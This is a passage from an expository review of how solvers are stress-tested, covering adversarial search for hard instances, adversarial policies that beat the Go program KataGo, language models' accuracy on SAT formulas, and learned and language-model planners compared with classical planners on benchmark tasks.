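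The last column of the table shows why the final step is necessary. One 20-city instance took 9.97 seconds with the seven seeds used in the search and 1.31 seconds with new ones, so most of its apparent difficulty came from those particular seeds.

Instances that are hard for one solver can be easy for another. A SAT solver outside the group of three needed 0.63 seconds for the formula that took each of the three at least 9 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues added that solver to the group and searched again, they found formulas that were slow for all four, but the fastest solver needed only 1.36 seconds on the hardest one.

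The four studies used about 184,000 hours of processor time, roughly half of it to compare hundreds of optimizers. Fravel and colleagues estimate that the recommended workflow needs a few hundred to a few thousand processor hours per problem. They propose that every paper on a new solver report the worst instances such a search finds.

### When the target can be wrong

Instances that are slow for an exact solver may not make a learned solver fail, so finding the learned solver's failures requires a separate search. On one of the 20-city instances, simple local search got within 1% of the best tour in 262 of 300 attempts. The exact solver probably spent most of its time proving that no shorter tour existed, which a routing network never tries to do.

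For a network that does the same amount of computation on every instance of a given size, the search should maximize error instead of running time. The error could be the optimality gap for routing, or the number of violated clauses in a formula known to have a solution for a SAT solver that returns assignments. Measuring it requires a correct answer for each candidate instance, which can come from a complete solver if the instances are small, or from the rules for safe changes described above.

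The measure should also change gradually. If a solver has been right on every instance tried so far, a record of right and wrong answers doesn't show the optimizer which instances are closer to causing a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) solves this for networks trained to continue chess games. The attacker plays legal moves, and the network fails if it replies with an illegal one. At each turn, the attacker picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. A move that raises this probability from 0.1% to 2% is progress, even though the network will almost certainly still play legally. The rules of chess determine whether a reply is legal, so checking for a failure doesn't require solving the position.

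The paper also tests a less direct attack, which plays the moves to which the network assigns the lowest probability. These moves lead to positions unlike those in the training data, but the network does not always fail in such positions.

The time a search takes depends heavily on how quickly the solver answers. Five runs of 100,000 tests take about 14 hours if a network answers in a tenth of a second. If a reasoning model takes a minute per answer, they take almost a year of model time, so a tester would have to run many copies in parallel. If a model samples its answers, its results can vary between runs, as they can with different random seeds, so the tester should repeat each apparent failure several times before counting it.

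### Beating superhuman Go programs

A natural defence is to use the network only to guide a classical search algorithm, which looks ahead for mistakes. The Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human, works this way. Its network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and a tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit.

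In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), such opponents won over 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateurs beat them easily. The most successful attack, called the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

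More search did not remove the weakness. A stronger version of the attack could win even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. This is likely because a tree search has to stop somewhere and rely on the network's estimates of the positions it has reached. If the network misjudges all of those positions in the same way, searching more of them doesn't help. Other Go programs share the weakness: one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

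Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the cyclic pattern, alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and replaced its network with one of a different type. The two kinds of training stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against the defended programs beat all three defences. One new attacker, which did not use the cyclic pattern, won 91% of its games against a version of KataGo that had undergone such training and used 512 visits per move.

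The defences did have some value. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, says that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking the undefended program. FAR AI, the research group behind the work, adds on its project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any single fixed attack was quick and easy. A developer who has retrained a solver on its known failures should therefore expect it to pass the old test, and run a new search before concluding anything from that result.

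In Go, unlike in most planning, an opponent benefits from the program's mistakes. Nobody arranges a delivery firm's customers to confuse its software, so an attacker's 91% success rate at Go is weak evidence of how often routes will be bad. Go is a closer comparison when someone who supplies part of the instance can gain from a bad answer, such as a bidder in an auction decided by a solver.

### When a search finds nothing

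An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret than a successful one, which proves that the solver can fail. Fravel and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how badly a solver can perform, for one way of writing instances and one search budget. When the gain is small, as it was for the Hamiltonian cycle problem, they can't tell whether worse instances of that size don't exist or the search was too weak to find them.

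Their own comparisons show that a search can miss much harder instances. The hardest 20-city instance that their main search found took 8 seconds with new seeds, but one of the same size from a published collection designed to be hard took 29. Random testing can miss far more, as it did in the flow-shop experiment.

Testing every instance shows whether a solver fails on any of them, but this is feasible only for very small sizes. Yehuda and colleagues checked 537 million query pairs this way. For larger sizes, a tester can first run the search on a solver with a known weakness, such as an older version of the same network. If the search finds that weakness within its budget but finds none in the new version, that is some evidence that the new version has no similar weaknesses, though not that it has no other kinds. If the search misses the known weakness, finding none in the new version is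 little evidence that it has none.

Neither outcome gives a failure rate. An optimizer is designed to search unusual instances, so its candidates may cause errors far more often than ordinary instances do.

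## Language models on satisfiability problems

A July 2026 comparison found no consistent link between the formulas that slow down classical solvers and those that language models fail on, although earlier, less controlled results near the satisfiability threshold seemed to show one. Such a link would make testing much faster. Searching for failures takes a long time when the solver is a reasoning model, but a tester could use a classical solver to find hard formulas in seconds and give only those to the model.

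### Accuracy by clause density

Hazra and colleagues tested five models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. The main experiment presented each formula as a menu puzzle, in which each clause is a diner who likes some dishes and dislikes others. A diner is happy if the group orders a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model must list what to order and what to leave out, or return two empty lists if no order pleases everyone.

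GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all released between May 2024 and February 2025, did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, also did worse near the threshold, but it was still more accurate there than the other four were on easy formulas. R1 is V3 with further training, so their difference in accuracy probably comes from the reasoning training described earlier.

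A dip at the threshold does not by itself show that models and solvers find the same formulas hard, because guessing would produce a similar dip. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, a random assignment satisfies the whole formula about 26% of the time, but with 43 clauses, close to the threshold, it does so about 0.3% of the time. At high densities almost no formula has a solution, so a model that returns empty lists without solving anything is usually right. Neither shortcut works near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues saw some models use the second one, declaring a long formula unsatisfiable because it looked too complex to solve by hand.

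Two further results suggest that the four older models relied on such shortcuts and that R1 relied on them much less. On satisfiable formulas, the older models were more accurate when a larger share of all possible assignments were solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share. R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT, which has a fast exact algorithm, but the older models did worse near the 2-SAT threshold.

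R1's answers grew longer as the density rose and stayed long even well above the threshold, where formulas become easier for classical solvers. After one strategy failed to find a solution, R1 often tried others before it concluded that there was none.

### When "satisfiable" is the default answer

Zhang and colleagues gave language models larger formulas, with 75 variables and densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models were right nearly every time at 3.5, but most were wrong nearly every time at 5.0 and above because they answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Only GPT-5, from August 2025, answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as the density rose, although its share of such answers fell later and more gradually than the share of formulas that were satisfiable. OpenAI's older o1 instead leaned towards "unsatisfiable".

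Accuracy can be misleading when the share of satisfiable formulas changes with density. If 95 of 100 low-density formulas are satisfiable but only 5 of 100 high-density ones are, a program that always prints "satisfiable" scores 95% on the first set and 5% on the second. A plot of its accuracy against density would show a sharp drop around the threshold, even though the program never reads the formulas.

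Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas to remove this effect. They started with unsatisfiable formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0, where few formulas are unsatisfiable. They then made each one satisfiable with one small edit, such as negating a literal, replacing it with another variable, or deleting a clause. A classical solver confirmed both labels. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly.

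The table compares accuracy and ADR for four imaginary solvers on ten pairs.

| Solver | Right on satisfiable | Right on unsatisfiable | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Coin flips (average) | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Biased towards "satisfiable" | 10 | 6 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Unbiased | 8 | 8 | 80% | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The last row gives a range because the ADR depends on which pairs contain the errors. If the two errors on satisfiable formulas are in the same pairs as the two errors on unsatisfiable ones, the solver gets eight pairs right. If all four errors are in different pairs, it gets six. In general, if the solver is right on a fraction *s* of the satisfiable formulas and a fraction *u* of the unsatisfiable ones, the ADR is between *s* + *u* − 1 and the smaller of *s* and *u*.

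Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs for each number of variables. Scores were close to 1 on the smallest formulas. With 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2, which is worse than random guessing, but their accuracy stayed around 50%. A model that falls back on a default answer would produce this combination of low scores and 50% accuracy.

GPT-5 scored 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables and 0.35 on formulas with 50. At 50 variables, only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The 0.35 must cover only those finished runs, because the score could not have exceeded about 0.2 if unfinished runs had counted as errors. GPT-5 therefore got both formulas right in at most about 7% of all 50-variable pairs. Most of its failures at this size were timeouts, which a user would notice, but the answers it returned were not much better than chance.

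On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5 kept a high score up to 50 variables. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, failed on almost every 2-SAT pair with more than 10 variables. So whether a problem has a fast method did matter for GPT-5. Part of its advantage on 2-SAT may come from shorter input, since 2-SAT formulas have smaller clauses and become unsatisfiable at much lower densities.

### The same problem in another form

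Zhang and colleagues then translated the pairs into vertex cover problems and into packing puzzles, in which the objects fit only if the formula is satisfiable. Overall, the models gave the same verdict on the translated problem as on the formula in 75.3% of vertex cover cases and 80.2% of packing cases. The researchers take this as a sign that models apply stable decision rules whatever the form of the problem.

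High agreement is weak evidence of that, because a model that always answers "yes" agrees with itself every time. GPT-5's pair scores are more informative. With 25 variables, its ADR was 0.79 on formulas but about 0.27 on the matching vertex cover problems, which is close to guessing. When a model's answers to the two versions differed, its answer on the formula was right in 73% of cases for vertex cover and 53% for packing.

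The translation also makes the input longer. A formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a graph of at least 270 nodes if each clause turns into a triangle, as in the translation shown earlier. The drop may therefore be due as much to the longer input as to the change in form. Either way, a good score on formulas doesn't show that a model can handle the same constraints written as a graph.

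Zhang and colleagues argue that performance on SAT sets an upper limit for tasks that reduce to it, because a system that translates a task into SAT can succeed only if it solves the resulting formula correctly. GPT-5's vertex cover score is consistent with this argument. But a model that answers a scheduling question directly doesn't have to solve the corresponding formula, and many real scheduling problems are easier than these random formulas.

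### Separating density from proof difficulty

Near the threshold, density and solver difficulty rise together, so a test on random formulas can't show which of them affects a model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated them with Tseitin formulas, which express a puzzle about a graph. Each edge is a variable, and each node requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. If a node with edges *x*, *y* and *z* requires an odd number, its clauses are:

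- *x* or *y* or *z*
- *x* or not *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or not *y* or *z*

Every edge touches two nodes, so the counts of true edges at all the nodes add up to an even number. If an odd number of nodes require an odd count, the puzzle has no solution. Verma set the requirements this way, so all the Tseitin formulas were unsatisfiable.

The formulas came from two kinds of graph, ladders and expanders. Cutting a ladder's two side rails at any point separates the graph, so a solver can work along it piece by piece. An expander is so well connected that no small cut separates it into large parts. Solvers that learn clauses from contradictions need exponentially long proofs for the expander formulas but only proofs of polynomial length for the ladder formulas. Both kinds of formula have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three literals per clause.

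Verma counted the contradictions, or conflicts, that Glucose, a standard solver, reached before it finished. Glucose reached 3.3 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders with 12 variables, and 51 times as many with about 60. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers at the larger sizes.

Three language models then judged formulas with 12 to 30 variables. The table gives their accuracy on 60 formulas of each kind and Glucose's median number of conflicts at about 24 variables. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025 and Mistral Large 3 from December 2025.

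| Formulas | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random with density 6, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random with density 3, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

If the formulas that are hard for solvers were also hard for language models, all three models would do better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32 (calculated before rounding). Together, the models did 1.7 points better on ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, they were right slightly more often on those where Glucose ran into more conflicts (a correlation of 0.15). They did worst or nearly worst on the dense random formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable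 ones for Glucose.

Verma also measured how much a reasoning model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, writes. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it typically wrote 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, even though expanders are harder for solvers. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could be due to chance. On the dense random formulas, every run that gave a verdict reached the smaller limit, and only 3.6% of the verdicts were right. R1 also gave long answers above the threshold. Glucose can prove a dense formula unsatisfiable after at most a few dozen conflicts, but a model that looks for a solution in writing may keep looking until it reaches the token limit.

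### How far the comparison goes

The ratio of 51 overstates the difference in difficulty that the models faced. The ratio was about 3.5 between 12 and 24 variables, and it passed 10 only at 36, beyond the sizes in the accuracy test. Verma used only small formulas because accuracy approaches zero on larger ones. A model might still respond to a larger difference in difficulty, but that couldn't be tested with these models.

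The test also included no satisfiable Tseitin formulas. A model's accuracy on expanders is therefore the share of them that it called unsatisfiable, and the gaps may reflect a tendency to give the same answer to formulas that look alike. Changing the requirement at one node makes a Tseitin formula satisfiable, so pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would be easy to build.

Expander formulas are also hard only for some methods. The counting argument above proves in a few lines that there is no solution, and it works equally well for ladders and expanders. A model that recognised the structure could use this argument on both.

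In the workshop study *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) expected the opposite, that the difficulty of proving a formula unsatisfiable should help explain where models fail. They kept the number of clauses equal across several families of Tseitin formulas and found that some were still much harder than others for language models. They also found strong biases towards one verdict behind the overall accuracy. Verma points out that the families also differed in number of variables, input length and clause size. The two results are compatible because the structure of a formula can strongly affect a model's performance in a different way from how it affects a solver's.

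Verma's three main models answer without long reasoning, and stronger models existed when the study came out. Verma also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, but left it out of the main results because it gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas. A solver's conflict count is a poor way to choose test formulas for the three main models. Whether it works better for the strongest reasoning models is still unknown.

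### Renaming the variables

A pigeonhole formula requires *n* + 1 pigeons to each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes. It is unsatisfiable, and its proofs are also exponentially long for clause-learning solvers. Verma took five of these formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. In the eight-clause formula from earlier, this could mean swapping *a* and *c* throughout and reordering the clauses. Such changes may affect a complete solver's speed but can't change the right answer.

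Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five original formulas but only 6.7% of the new versions. Llama 4 also judged 6.7% of the new versions correctly, but it got all five originals wrong.

Llama 3.3 may have recognised the standard layout of the pigeonhole problem, a famous textbook example. In a further test, it wrongly called 18.8% of satisfiable pigeonhole look-alikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random formulas with the same size and density. For Llama 4, the difference was only 2.1 points, so recognition doesn't explain both models' behaviour. The experiment also changed names and order together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built 2-SAT formulas that could help settle this, because a tester can vary their logical structure separately from surface features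 such as wording and clause order.

Users can easily test a model by renaming the variables in a formula and comparing its verdicts on the two versions. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. Matching verdicts are much weaker evidence that the model is right, since a model that always answers "satisfiable" will pass every time.

### Asking for a proof

Verma scored only the verdicts, so a lucky guess counted as much as an answer reached by sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues asked for an assignment with each "satisfiable" answer, and models with a higher ADR more often gave valid assignments. Justifying an "unsatisfiable" answer requires a proof instead.

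In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write logical proofs that a program could check. Scores varied widely, even among models from 2025. In one set of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs 94% of the time, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. In a harder set, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Models also often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone.

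These tasks require a proof that a conclusion follows from given statements, so the scores can't be read as success rates on SAT. But they show that requiring a proof can distinguish models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests.

### Transformers trained on a solver's steps

R1 learned its search from rewards for correct answers. Another approach is to train a network on the steps of a working solver. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) studied this approach with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

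They first proved that for any limit on the number of variables and clauses, there is a transformer that solves every 3-SAT formula within that limit. It writes out a search with guesses and backtracking, as R1 does. The network needs only seven layers because it can examine all the clauses at once. With *p* variables, it may write up to *p* × 2ᵖ⁺¹ steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. They built such a network by setting its weights directly, and it solved every test formula with up to 20 variables in fewer than 500 steps.

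Pan and colleagues then tested whether training could produce the same skill. They trained small language models on 500,000 formulas with worked solutions. Some models were trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on formulas with 11 to 15. All the formulas had densities near the threshold. The models' verdicts were right more than 99% of the time on new formulas of the same sizes, including kinds absent from a model's training data. The written steps were less reliable, and some correct verdicts came from solutions that contained mistakes. Between 86% and 99% of solutions were free of mistakes, depending on the training and test data.

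Accuracy dropped sharply when the formulas had more variables than those in training. Pan and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it never reached a verdict, so some of these failures would be obvious to a user. The drop fits their theory, in which the network's size depends on the number of variables. In their construction, attention also picks out the relevant information less precisely as formulas grow, much as it did in the routing networks on larger maps. These models had at most 160 million parameters and were trained only on solver steps, so the result doesn't establish a limit for large reasoning models.

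### Scores for models from 2026

The newest results use puzzles from *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to turn random formulas into short stories with one condition per clause. It then translated the stories back into formulas and compared these with the originals. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) reported scores on 525 of these puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, answered 93.0% correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from 2026, 92.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, 56.0%.

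If about half the puzzles are satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, the models can't have earned the two high scores by favoring one answer by default. An accuracy of 92% would then mean that the model was right on at least 84% of the puzzles of each kind. Both models therefore do much better here than most of the older models did on paired formulas, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. If the models could run a SAT solver while answering, the scores would overstate their own reasoning.

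Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model from 2026, to translate each puzzle into a formula, pass it to a solver and report the result. Training raised its accuracy from 14.1%, when it rarely gave its answer in the required format, to 97.2%. But only 94.0% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the originals, so in at least 3% of cases the model gave the right verdict after sending the solver the wrong formula.

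## Trained policies and language models as planners

In planning, every choice changes which actions are possible next. If the truck in the earlier delivery example leaves Paris without the package, it can't unload the package in London, and every later step that relies on that unloading fails too.

A trained policy is a network that takes the current state and picks one action at a time, within a single domain such as delivery or stacking blocks. A language model can read a task from any domain, and it usually writes the whole plan at once. The policy chooses only among legal actions, so its typical failure is to keep acting without reaching the goal, which is easy to see. The language model has to keep track of the state in its own text, and it can produce a plan that looks complete but contains an illegal action.

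### How a policy picks its next action

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, train a GNN to estimate how many more steps a task needs from any state. They train it on small tasks solved by an optimal planner. The policy computes the state each legal action would lead to and takes the action that leads to the lowest estimate. In the delivery example, loading the package leaves two steps, driving and unloading, while driving off empty leaves four because the truck has to come back first. The policy is not allowed to revisit a state, so it can't loop.

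Estimating every possible next state is slow when there are many legal actions. In a second paper, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) instead score all the actions from the current state in a single pass. This made three types of network 4 to 18 times faster, averaged over ten domains.

However, the faster networks planned badly with ordinary training, because the training examples contained only the actions that the optimal planner took. The networks learned to score those actions accurately but gave nearly the same score to all the others, so their choices were close to random. Müller and colleagues fixed this by penalizing low scores for the other actions. If the shortest plan from a state has six steps, the planner's action should score 6 and every other action at least 7. The score of 7 is sometimes wrong, since two actions can be equally good, but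 the policy only needs to rank one good action first.

### Relations among three objects

The network passes messages between objects that appear together in a fact, such as a truck and the city it is in. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) connects what such networks can compute to C₂, a restricted logic that allows counting but only two variables in a statement. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) show that C₂ cannot express the rule that a key opens a lock if they have the same shape, because the rule needs three variables, for the key, the lock and the shape.

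The problem has been demonstrated on small grids where a robot has to get past blocked cells to a goal. Only one free path leads there, so the robot only has to keep moving forward. The task description has an object for each column and each row but none for individual cells. To measure distances around the obstacles, the network would have to relate one column to two neighbouring rows, or one row to two columns. The plain network can only estimate the distance as if nothing were in the way, and it solved 59.72% of the test grids. An extended network that also passes messages among groups of three objects solved all of them. The test grids had at most 32 cells, barely more than the training grids, so their size doesn't explain the failures.

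In Logistics, a delivery domain with trucks and an airplane, the plain network solved 10 of 20 tasks and the extended one solved all 20. More training examples would not close this gap, because the plain network can't represent the relation it needs. But the extended network stores a list of numbers for every pair of objects, and its extra messages slow training. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the extended network solved only 11 of 18 tasks, while the plain network solved them all.

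This limit can also produce poor plans that still reach the goal, which a check of success alone would miss. In the Vacuum domain, several robots can each travel only along certain routes, and one of them has to clean a dirty spot. Both networks succeeded in all 20 tests, but the plain network's median plan had 141 steps, compared with 9 for the extended network. Ståhlberg and colleagues say that the plain network's robots reach the spot incidentally.

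### How success changes as tasks grow

Researchers often test policies on tasks from the International Planning Competition (IPC). Gros and colleagues point out that these tasks have large gaps between sizes, and that a policy's success rate at any one size is usually 0% or 100%. They generated enough random tasks of every size to estimate the success rate reliably, and found that it declined with size in a way that wasn't visible on the competition tasks.

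Gros and colleagues also found that success on large tasks depends heavily on which version of the network a developer keeps. Training produces a new version after every pass through the data, and developers usually keep the one that does best on a fixed set of tasks somewhat larger than the training tasks. Gros and colleagues instead chose a version by enlarging the tasks until the network failed. In Logistics, the version with the lowest prediction error on the fixed set stayed above 30% success only up to 13 objects, while the version they chose from the same training run did so up to 29 objects.

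The next table, from Müller and colleagues, shows how many objects a problem could contain before each policy's success rate fell below 30%. The tests stopped at 100 objects.

| Domain | Estimates remaining steps | Scores actions, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 54 |
| Floortile | 8 | 60 |
| Logistics | 47 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 100 |
| Transport | 72 | 100 |

With one minute per task, the best of these policies solved 59.7% of the competition's own tasks on average. LAMA, a strong classical planner that needs no training, solved 54.9% when it stopped at its first plan.

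*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger lead. Before each choice, the policy runs a short search that keeps only states in which something is true for the first time. The network then picks one of these states to jump to, and it can't go back. The table shows how many tasks each method solved in ten domains, out of 300 at each difficulty level.

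| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies | 253 | 233 | 182 | 668 |
| LAMA | 285 | 193 | 108 | 586 |

The policies do worse than LAMA on the easy tasks but better on the hard ones, whereas most of the routing networks fell further behind as maps grew. A likely reason is that many planning domains have a simple rule that works at any size. In Blocksworld, one such rule is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. The policy was trained on tasks with at most 20 blocks and solved every Blocksworld task, including one with 488 blocks.

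The comparison favours the policies somewhat. Each domain had its own network, chosen from five training runs of up to 12 hours. Aichmüller and colleagues also ran the five best versions on the competition tasks and reported the best result, but a user has to choose a version before knowing how well it will perform.

The policies mostly fail where no simple rule works. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked cells and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can ruin the task. The policies solved 13 of 90 Sokoban tasks, while LAMA solved 44. In Floortile, where robots paint tiles and can trap themselves, the policies solved none and LAMA solved 15. The training method probably explains the Floortile result. These policies learned by trial and error and succeeded too rarely there to learn much, whereas the policies of Müller and colleagues, which learned from optimal plans, solved 38%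 of the Floortile tasks.

### Finding avoidable failures

A policy that doesn't reach the goal may have made a mistake, or it may have started from a state where the goal was unreachable. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls a state a bug only if the policy fails from there although a plan exists, or reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary.

Steinmetz and colleagues generate test states by random walks, which can favour states where the policy does badly or that differ from those already seen. Their method then tries to prove that each state is a bug. A minimum plan length is not enough to prove this. If the policy takes 40 steps and every plan needs at least 10, the best plan may still have 40. They show that, in general, confirming a bug with such bounds requires finding a better solution than the policy's. This is a problem because people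 want learned policies most where planning is slow.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses earlier versions of the network being tested to find better solutions with little computation. If an earlier version finds a plan from a state where the final version fails, that state is a bug. Even a version that never reaches the goal may find a shortcut for part of the route. The table shows the results of combining this method with older ones such as local search. The policies use ASNets, a different type of network from the ones above.

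| Domain | States where the policy failed | Of these, a plan exists in at least | States where it succeeded | Of these, a cheaper plan exists in at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 1,956 | 99.2% | 1,169 | 37.7% |
| Blocksworld | 675 | 75.0% | 3,983 | 77.4% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 73.2% | 600 | 28.5% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 9.6% | 494 | 32.4% |
| Spanner | 611 | 4.9% | 4,895 | 79.8% |
| Miconic | 0 | – | 5,809 | 63.2% |

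In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples on another planet, nearly every failure was avoidable. The low figure for Spanner is harder to interpret. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end, and can't go back for any that were missed. Many of the random walks probably left too many spanners behind for any policy to succeed, but a test that finds no plan doesn't show that none exists.

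The Miconic policy, which controls an elevator, never failed, but at least 63% of its plans were suboptimal. A test that only checked whether the passengers arrived would have missed this.

Different versions of a network often fail on different tasks, so running several can help. In Floortile, ten versions run in turn solved 33 of 60 tasks, while the chosen version alone solved 22. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) also use bug tests during training, both to choose the final version and to decide which intermediate versions to continue from.

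### Early tests of language models

Language models did poorly in the first systematic tests of their planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that only about 3% of the models' plans ran without errors and reached the goal. PlanBench, a 2023 set of planning tests, became a standard measure of progress. One of its puzzles, Mystery Blocksworld, is ordinary block stacking with the names disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, did well on this puzzle but got worse as the required plans grew longer, whereas a classical planner solved every instance.

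### The 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models much harder tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 IPC and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. For each task, a model received the domain file, the task file, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had one attempt. A task counted as solved only if the validator accepted the plan.

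In the 2026 version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the files with random strings, the model still solved 231. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, so the model roughly matched the best planner on these tasks even without helpful names, although it was weaker in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic.

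The table gives the results by domain for two models from 2025 and for LAMA, which had 30 minutes per task and stopped at its first plan.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
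| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks in total, but each did better in different domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner combined, and 49 fewer in the other six domains. The totals therefore don't help in choosing between them for a job like Rovers.

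Like GPT-5, the trained policies of Aichmüller and colleagues easily beat LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner and lose to it in Rovers and Sokoban. This suggests that both kinds of learned planner do best where a simple rule works and LAMA's search works poorly. Miconic and Blocksworld also have simple rules, and the trained policies solved every task in both. GPT-5 didn't, perhaps because the plans are so long. LAMA's longest plan was 1,438 steps in Miconic and 1,194 in Blocksworld.

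After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about two fifths fewer (93, down from 157). Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the models still rely on what the names mean. A model that can draw on how trucks usually work may make little use of the stated rule for "load", which could cause errors in a company where loading has an unusual precondition. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall, but the change varied by domain, with 14 fewer solved in Miconic and seven more in Blocksworld. Each task was attempted only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

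LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of GPU memory. So even where a language model matches a planner, it uses far more computing power.

### Results that depend on the setup

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on four PlanBench domains. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on each, including 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld and averaged about 28% across the four domains. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%.

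GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be a much worse planner than GPT-5-mini, so its much lower score may be due to the setup, such as how much reasoning each model did. The scoring is also a concern because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference solution, and most planning tasks have many valid plans. Such a judge can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference or accept a plan with an illegal step.

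Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that studies can count tasks as solved when the plans are invalid. They recommend checking plans with an independent validator, testing on newly generated tasks, and running classical planners with the same resources. Corrêa and colleagues follow the first two recommendations. The third is difficult with commercial models because the companies don't disclose their hardware.

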